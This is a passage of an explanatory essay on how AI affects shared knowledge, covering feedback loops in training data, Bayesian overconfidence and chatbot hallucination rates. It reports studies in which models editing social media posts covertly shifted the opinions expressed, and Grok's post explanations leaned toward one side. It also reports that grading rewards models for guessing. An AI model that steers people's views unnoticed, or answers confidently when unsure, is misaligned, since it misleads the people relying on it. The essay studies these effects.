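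Their other main objection is that the basic model gives AI no role in producing general knowledge. They cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, whose predictions are available to all biologists. Automatic checks on proofs and programs are another source of knowledge from outside the loop. AI might also help people share more of what they learn, for instance by turning a doctor's notes on an unusual case into a publishable report. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar do consider AI-generated data in an extension of their model, and find that some general knowledge then survives even if people stop making an effort.

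Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model makes one choice and is then replaced, so old and young never overlap. Robbins argues that overlapping generations would change the paper's conclusions about stability. Older people who learned before AI could slow a decline by teaching younger ones, but preventing it would depend on their pupils continuing to learn for themselves.

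The best evidence of reduced effort comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite research finding that questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites. We can't calculate the elasticity from this drop because nobody knows how much ChatGPT reduced the reward for posting. The elasticity would be about 4 if the reward fell by 7 percent, but about 0.4 if it halved. Programmers may also have moved their discussions to private chats and company websites, or spent the time they saved on harder problems.

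### When AI edits what people say to each other

AI can also affect a consensus without retraining, by changing the messages people send one another. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on disputed topics while preserving the writer's meaning. The models still tended to shift the opinion expressed. Google's Gemma 3, for example, made the posts it edited more favourable to feminism and legal abortion, and less favourable to atheism.

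Models from different companies mostly shifted posts in the same direction, so using several of them would not cancel out the effect. A model's answers about a topic also don't reliably predict how it will edit posts about it. On atheism, the models' answers to direct questions were favourable, but their edits tended to make other people's posts less favourable.

To see how small edits might add up, the researchers used a model in which people partly keep their original opinion and partly adopt what they read from others. The AI acts like an invisible extra neighbour who talks to everyone and never changes its mind. Suppose that opinions average 50 on a 100-point scale, and that the AI moves every post a tenth of the way towards 80. The average post moves by 3 points. If people give 30 percent of the weight to their original opinion and 70 percent to what they read, the average opinion eventually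 settles at:

(0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 80) / (1 − 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 55.7

The total shift is 5.7 points, almost twice the size of the edit, because people respond to edited posts with their own posts, which the AI then edits too. In simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, with 60 percent of them using the AI, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the AI's initial effect on users' opinions.

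These figures assume that readers take an edited post as the writer's real opinion. If readers learned to recognise and discount polished posts, the effect would be smaller. The figures also assume that the 60 percent who use the AI apply it to every post, which few people would do. The AI's tendency to shift opinions comes from tests of real models, but the spread through the network is simulated.

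A platform can change the direction of such a shift with a single instruction. X has a button that asks Grok to explain a post, and Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced this feature using the instructions the company had published. They tried it on 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed them. Grok's explanations backed the writer's side much more often when the post opposed abortion rights. When the researchers removed an instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives", the difference was no longer statistically significant. An X user might therefore read a post that one AI had made more favourable to abortion rights next to an explanation from another AI that leaned the opposite way.

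Edited conversation also makes it harder to find fresh human text for training. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that developers can filter out machine-written text but can't restore the independence of people whose opinions AI has already influenced. A person who types out a chatbot's claim from memory produces text that passes as human but contains no new evidence, and Le's formula would count it as a copy.

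### How to tell whether the loop is operating

These papers make different predictions mainly because they make different assumptions about new evidence. In the model with the learning gap, no new evidence arrives after the start. In the lock-in model, it keeps arriving, but old evidence can outweigh it. In Le's model, even a modest supply prevents total loss. It would therefore be most useful to measure how much new training text reports something its writer observed, tested or looked up in an original source. Developers could estimate this by sampling recent documents and asking the writers how they knew what they wrote.

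It also matters whether people realise that a chatbot may be repeating their own views back to them. Researchers could show users an answer, tell half of them that it was based partly on comments by people like themselves, and see whether that half gave it less weight. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters chatbots' answers for randomly chosen users, so that researchers could test the AI's effect on people without an AI company's help.

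Outdated answers would be easier to track. Researchers could list facts that changed on a known date, such as a medical guideline or the head of a company, and record how long new models keep giving the old answer when they can't search the web. Le predicts the problem will grow as models write more of the training text, and will appear first in subjects where facts change quickly.

To test whether AI reduces human effort, Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams or companies that adopt AI at different times. They would count public contributions, such as answers, documentation and shared code, and how many people stop contributing altogether. If AI reduces the effort that maintains shared knowledge, contributions should fall most where AI is accurate and people have no professional duty to keep learning. The AI's advice in those fields should eventually get worse. If the advice keeps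 improving for many years while people contribute less, the theory of knowledge collapse is probably wrong, at least for those fields.

None of these measurements tracks a belief from AI to people and back to AI. Researchers could do that by tracing a specific mistake that began with a chatbot, such as an invented date, into text that people wrote and then into later models. A developer could train two small models that differed only in whether their data included those people's text. If only the model trained on that text repeated the mistake, that model must have learned the mistake from people who had learned it from AI.

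## Epistemic hubris in claims about AI and truth

Nobody has yet traced a belief from AI to people and back, but commentators already write confidently about whether AI is bringing the public closer to the truth. *Intellectualism, Anti-Intellectualism, and Epistemic Hubris in Red and Blue America* (Barker, DeTamble and Marietta, 2021) uses the term *epistemic hubris* for expressing more certainty about a factual matter than the evidence warrants. The paper draws on two nationally representative surveys to study the certainty Americans expressed.

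Hubris was common among supporters of both parties. It correlated with anti-intellectualism, which Barker and colleagues define as dislike of intellectuals and their institutions, and which is more common among Republicans. It also correlated with intellectualism, which means identifying as someone who likes to ponder things and learn for its own sake, and which is more common among Democrats. These correlations don't show that reading widely makes anyone overconfident, but they give little reason to expect the columnists, academics and bloggers who argue about AI to be more careful than other people.

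Someone who is sure that a tossed coin will land heads shows hubris even if they turn out to be right. But most of us are completely sure that the Earth orbits the Sun, and that is not hubris. Measuring hubris therefore requires judging how much certainty the evidence allows, and people who think the evidence on a question is conclusive will dispute any judgement that it is not.

### What someone would have to know

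A good survey could show that people's beliefs are becoming more alike. To say that AI is also moving those beliefs towards the truth, someone would need to know that chatbots' answers match what experts think, and have evidence beyond the experts' own agreement that the experts are right on that question.

Each requirement leaves room for error. Suppose a chatbot agrees with experts on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions, the experts are right on 90 percent, and the two kinds of failure are unrelated. The chatbot is right when it repeats a correct view or departs from a mistaken one:

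0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Someone who has checked only whether the chatbot matches the experts might claim 90 percent accuracy, when the true figure is 82.

Where people start also matters. Suppose someone thinks that 30 percent of a country's prisoners reoffend within a year of release, experts say 60 percent, and the truth is 40 percent. If a chatbot moves this person a fifth of the way towards the experts, to 36 percent, their error falls from 10 points to 4. If they adopt the experts' figure completely, their error doubles to 20. Moving part of the way towards mistaken experts can therefore make people's beliefs more accurate.

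Burn-Murdoch wrote that his simulation "strongly" supported his theory about chatbots. From Arse to Elbow quotes his bolder claim that language models' "underlying dynamics push them towards objective reality".

The bolder claim holds up for the supposed link between vaccines and autism, which the chatbots almost never endorsed and which large studies have looked for and not found. But most of the simulation concerned positions on a political scale, where a pull towards the middle of public opinion could look the same as a pull towards the truth. *From Arse to Elbow* suggests that the chatbots were merely drifting towards a median position.

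The results also count against the claim about "objective reality". Grok and its rivals drew people towards different points on the scale, and at most one of those points can match reality. Both could be closer to reality than the extremes are, but Burn-Murdoch can't know that without knowing where on the scale reality lies, if it lies there at all.

### The critics' burden of proof

From Arse to Elbow argues that some of today's fringe opinions may turn out to be right, and that language models "will certainly be wrong about many things" because expert opinion is. This is almost certainly true, but it is little help in judging any particular question. If experts agree on 1,000 claims and each has a 98 percent chance of being right, we should expect about 20 to be false. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are true is about one in 600 million. But someone who rejects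 one of the claims without knowing anything special about it still has a 98 percent chance of rejecting a truth.

A critic who says that AI is spreading a mistaken orthodoxy therefore has to say which part is mistaken and give evidence that the experts have missed or misjudged. From Arse to Elbow instead says that several left-wing "conspiracy theories" have recently proved right, and doesn't count those that proved wrong. If experts dismissed 500 claims in a year and 10 turned out to be true, a book about the 10 could persuade readers that dismissed claims are usually true, even though the other 490 were false.

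Even a success rate of 2 percent could justify testing dismissed claims. If each test costs 1 unit and each discovery is worth 100, then 500 tests would cost 500 units and produce about 10 discoveries, worth 1,000. This is a reason to investigate fringe claims, but not to believe them before they are tested. The real success rate is hard to find because people remember the outsiders who were right and forget most of the others. To measure it, researchers would need a list of dismissed claims made before anyone knew how they would turn out.

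Some critics claim less and so need less evidence. People who follow Mill in arguing that uniform opinion makes mistakes harder to find don't have to know where the mistakes are, only to show that some exist and that fewer people are looking for them. Rosen-Birch's objections in UnHerd to Burn-Murdoch's method don't depend on knowing the truth either, because a critic can show that a simulation is weak without knowing what a better one would have found. Even if they are right, though, these objections are not evidence that Burn-Murdoch's conclusion is false.

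### Reasoners who are certain they will reach the truth

Philosophers have debated a formal version of this kind of overconfidence. A *Bayesian* reasoner gives every possibility a probability and revises it by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. Mathematicians have proved that, in many settings, Bayesians who see the same evidence will almost certainly come to agree, provided none starts by ruling out what another thinks possible. Related theorems show that each will expect to reach the truth.

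Suppose a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. Ann is 90 percent sure that it favours heads, and Ben is 10 percent sure. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. If 30 tosses produce 20 heads and 10 tails, the odds rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Ann is now 99.99 percent sure, and Ben is 99.1 percent sure. If Ben had started at zero, no number of heads would have changed his mind.

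Belot (2013) points out in *Bayesian Orgulity* that tossing a coin will never show whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. Bayesians can admit that they may fail to answer a question like that. Belot's criticism concerns harder problems, on which Bayesians must be certain of success even though failure is, in one sense, typical.

For example, suppose Ann watches a machine that tosses a fair coin. The machine may jam, and once it does, every toss lands heads. She thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it will jam at some point. If it does, she thinks there is a one in two chance that the jam starts on the first toss, one in four on the second, and so on. A tail proves that the machine has not jammed yet, while a long run of heads suggests that it has. The table shows how her view changes over one possible sequence of tosses.

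| Toss | What has just happened | Ann's probability that the machine jams at some point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A tail | 33% |
| 3 | Two heads in a row | 58% |
| 4 | A tail | 6% |
| 9 | Five heads in a row | 57% |
| 10 | A tail | 0.1% |
| 21 | Eleven heads in a row | 57% |
| 22 | A tail | Almost 0% |

If the sequence continues like this, tails keep appearing, so the machine never jams. But the runs of heads also get longer, so Ann keeps changing her mind and never settles on the right answer. Under her own starting assumptions, this has probability zero, because a fair coin is extremely unlikely to keep producing such long runs.

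Belot calls failure typical in a mathematical sense that a game can illustrate. Two players take turns adding as many tosses as they like to the record. The first wants Ann to settle on the right answer, and the second wants her to keep changing her mind. The second player can always win by adding a tail and then enough heads on every turn. Ann can know all this when she chooses her starting probabilities, yet under the theory she must give failure a probability of zero. Belot writes that the theory makes "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory".

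Elga (2016), in *Bayesian humility*, replies that the theorems depend on *countable additivity*, an assumption that Bayesians are free to reject. It requires the probabilities of an endless list of separate possibilities to add up to the probability that one of them is true. This prevents Ann from treating every toss as an equally likely starting point for the jam, because infinitely many equal probabilities add up to either zero or infinity. Without the assumption, she could give each starting point a probability of zero and still give a 50 percent probability to the machine jamming eventually. No finite number of tosses would then move her from 50 percent, even if the machine had jammed at the start, and she could know this in advance. So a Bayesian can be humble, but only by accepting the odd result that a list of possibilities can have a positive probability overall when each one has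 a probability of zero.

In another reply to Belot, Cisewski and colleagues argue that his standard of modesty defeats itself because it forces reasoners into extreme opinions about how often heads will come up in the long run. They propose instead that rival opinions are modest if new facts can resolve the dispute between them. In *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, Nielsen and Stewart answer that Belot never endorsed the strong conditions this reply attacks, and that a better version of Belot's criticism survives.

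No chatbot user faces an infinite sequence of tosses, and a fair coin would almost never produce a sequence that makes Ann fail, so Belot's criticism applies more to a theory of rationality than to anyone's daily reasoning. But the theorems do show why expecting to reach the truth is weak evidence of reaching it. They guarantee that Ann will expect to succeed because of her own starting assumptions. Commentators who expect AI models to find the truth once they have enough data are also relying on an assumption, that the data can distinguish the truth from its rivals. Where it can't, more data won't help, just as more tosses wouldn't help Ann guess how much the coin is worth.

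### How often models guess

Chatbots can also express more certainty than they should, by answering questions when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions on which a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right:

**hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined or only partly answered)**

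In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59 percent. In late October, the rate was 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. A model that answers more questions correctly does not necessarily guess less often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra behind only Claude Fable 5.2 in how many of the questions it answers correctly.

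A rate of 50 percent does not mean that half of a model's answers are false. The firm also publishes a score that subtracts a model's wrong answers from its right ones, per 100 questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* gives a score of 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply roughly the following results for every 100 questions:

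| Model | Right | Wrong | Share of its answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 7% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly, but someone who believed every answer would have picked up almost four times as many falsehoods from it. The hallucination rate alone can also make a model look better than it is, since a model that declined every question would score zero. The questions are difficult, so models probably give a smaller share of wrong answers in everyday use.

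The usual way of grading models encourages guessing. If a test rewards right answers and does not penalise wrong ones, a model gains by attempting every question (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A guess with a 20 percent chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while declining scores nothing. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess loses 0.6 points on average, and guessing improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50 percent.

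When the firm introduced the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The leading models now give many more right answers than wrong ones, but the improvement is hard to measure exactly because the firm changed the questions in October. It removed questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

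### Whether users can tell

Users often can't tell when a model is guessing, which makes its wrong answers more harmful. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed participants answers and explanations from language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the participants did. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect those probabilities, participants' judgements improved.

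AI systems can help users by stating uncertainty. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with the help of an AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Less personal phrases, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

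Both experiments used older models. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but that may give users less practice at spotting them. Expressions of doubt help only if the model uses them more often when it is likely to be wrong. If every answer came with the same warning, users couldn't use it to tell which answers to check.

### A plan to correct the archive before training

In June 2025, Elon Musk wrote on X that xAI would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain Grok on the result. He argued that models learn too much "garbage" from uncorrected data. He also asked X users to reply with "divisive facts" for training Grok, by which he meant statements that were politically incorrect but true.

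Musk was right that training archives contain many errors, and every large developer filters its data to some extent. But to delete errors, Grok would have to recognise them. Suppose an archive contains a million claims, of which 5 percent are false, and an AI editor deletes 90 percent of the false claims and 5 percent of the true ones. It would delete more true claims (47,500) than false ones (45,000), though the share of false claims in the archive would still fall from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent.

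The result would be worse if the editor had learned its own mistakes from the archive, because it would tend to keep the errors most writers share and delete the few accounts that contradict them. An editor trained on medical writing from 2005 might have deleted a doctor's suggestion that babies should eat peanuts early, because it conflicted with official advice. The next model would have found no sign that anyone had disagreed. xAI could reduce this risk by keeping the original archive, publishing the changes, and letting outsiders check a random sample of the deletions.

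The replies Musk asked for raise a similar problem. A statement can be unpopular because it is false, or because it is true and unwelcome, and someone has to find out which before adding it to the archive. If Musk makes that judgement himself, the new model's agreement with him will not be evidence that he is right.

### What could justify more confidence

Commentators could put dates and probabilities on their predictions, as competitors in forecasting tournaments do. Someone who thinks chatbots spread expert knowledge could predict how many Americans in a particular 2029 survey will say that vaccines are linked to autism. A critic could name an expert claim that chatbots now repeat and give the probability that a trial already under way will contradict it.

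A standard way to score such predictions is to average the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose two commentators each make 20 predictions, and 16 of each come true. One of them claimed to be 99 percent sure every time and the other 80 percent. Their scores, where lower is better, are:

99 percent sure: 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.99² ≈ 0.196

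80 percent sure: 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

Their predictions came true equally often, so the entire difference in their scores comes from overconfidence. Someone who said 50 percent every time would score 0.25. Twenty predictions are too few to judge anyone reliably, but publishing scores would at least make it possible to start.

Checking how past expert consensus held up could show how much to trust an expert view on a question that is still open. *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), by Vinay Prasad and colleagues, reviewed ten years of articles in *The New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 that tested an established medical practice. Of these, 146 (40 percent) contradicted the practice and 138 (38 percent) supported it. The 40 percent figure can't be applied to medicine as a whole, because researchers are more likely to test practices that somebody doubts, and journals are more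 likely to publish surprising results. But it suggests that once doctors doubt a practice enough to test it, its place in the guidelines is weak evidence that it works.

Researchers could test chatbots in the same way using medical trials. Before each trial's results come out, they would record the probability each chatbot gives that the current guideline will hold up. After a few hundred trials, they could compare the probabilities for guidelines that held up with those for guidelines that failed. A chatbot that only repeated the guidelines would have given about the same probabilities for both groups. If a chatbot had given clearly lower probabilities for the guidelines that failed, its answers would contain information about the truth beyond what the experts had agreed on.
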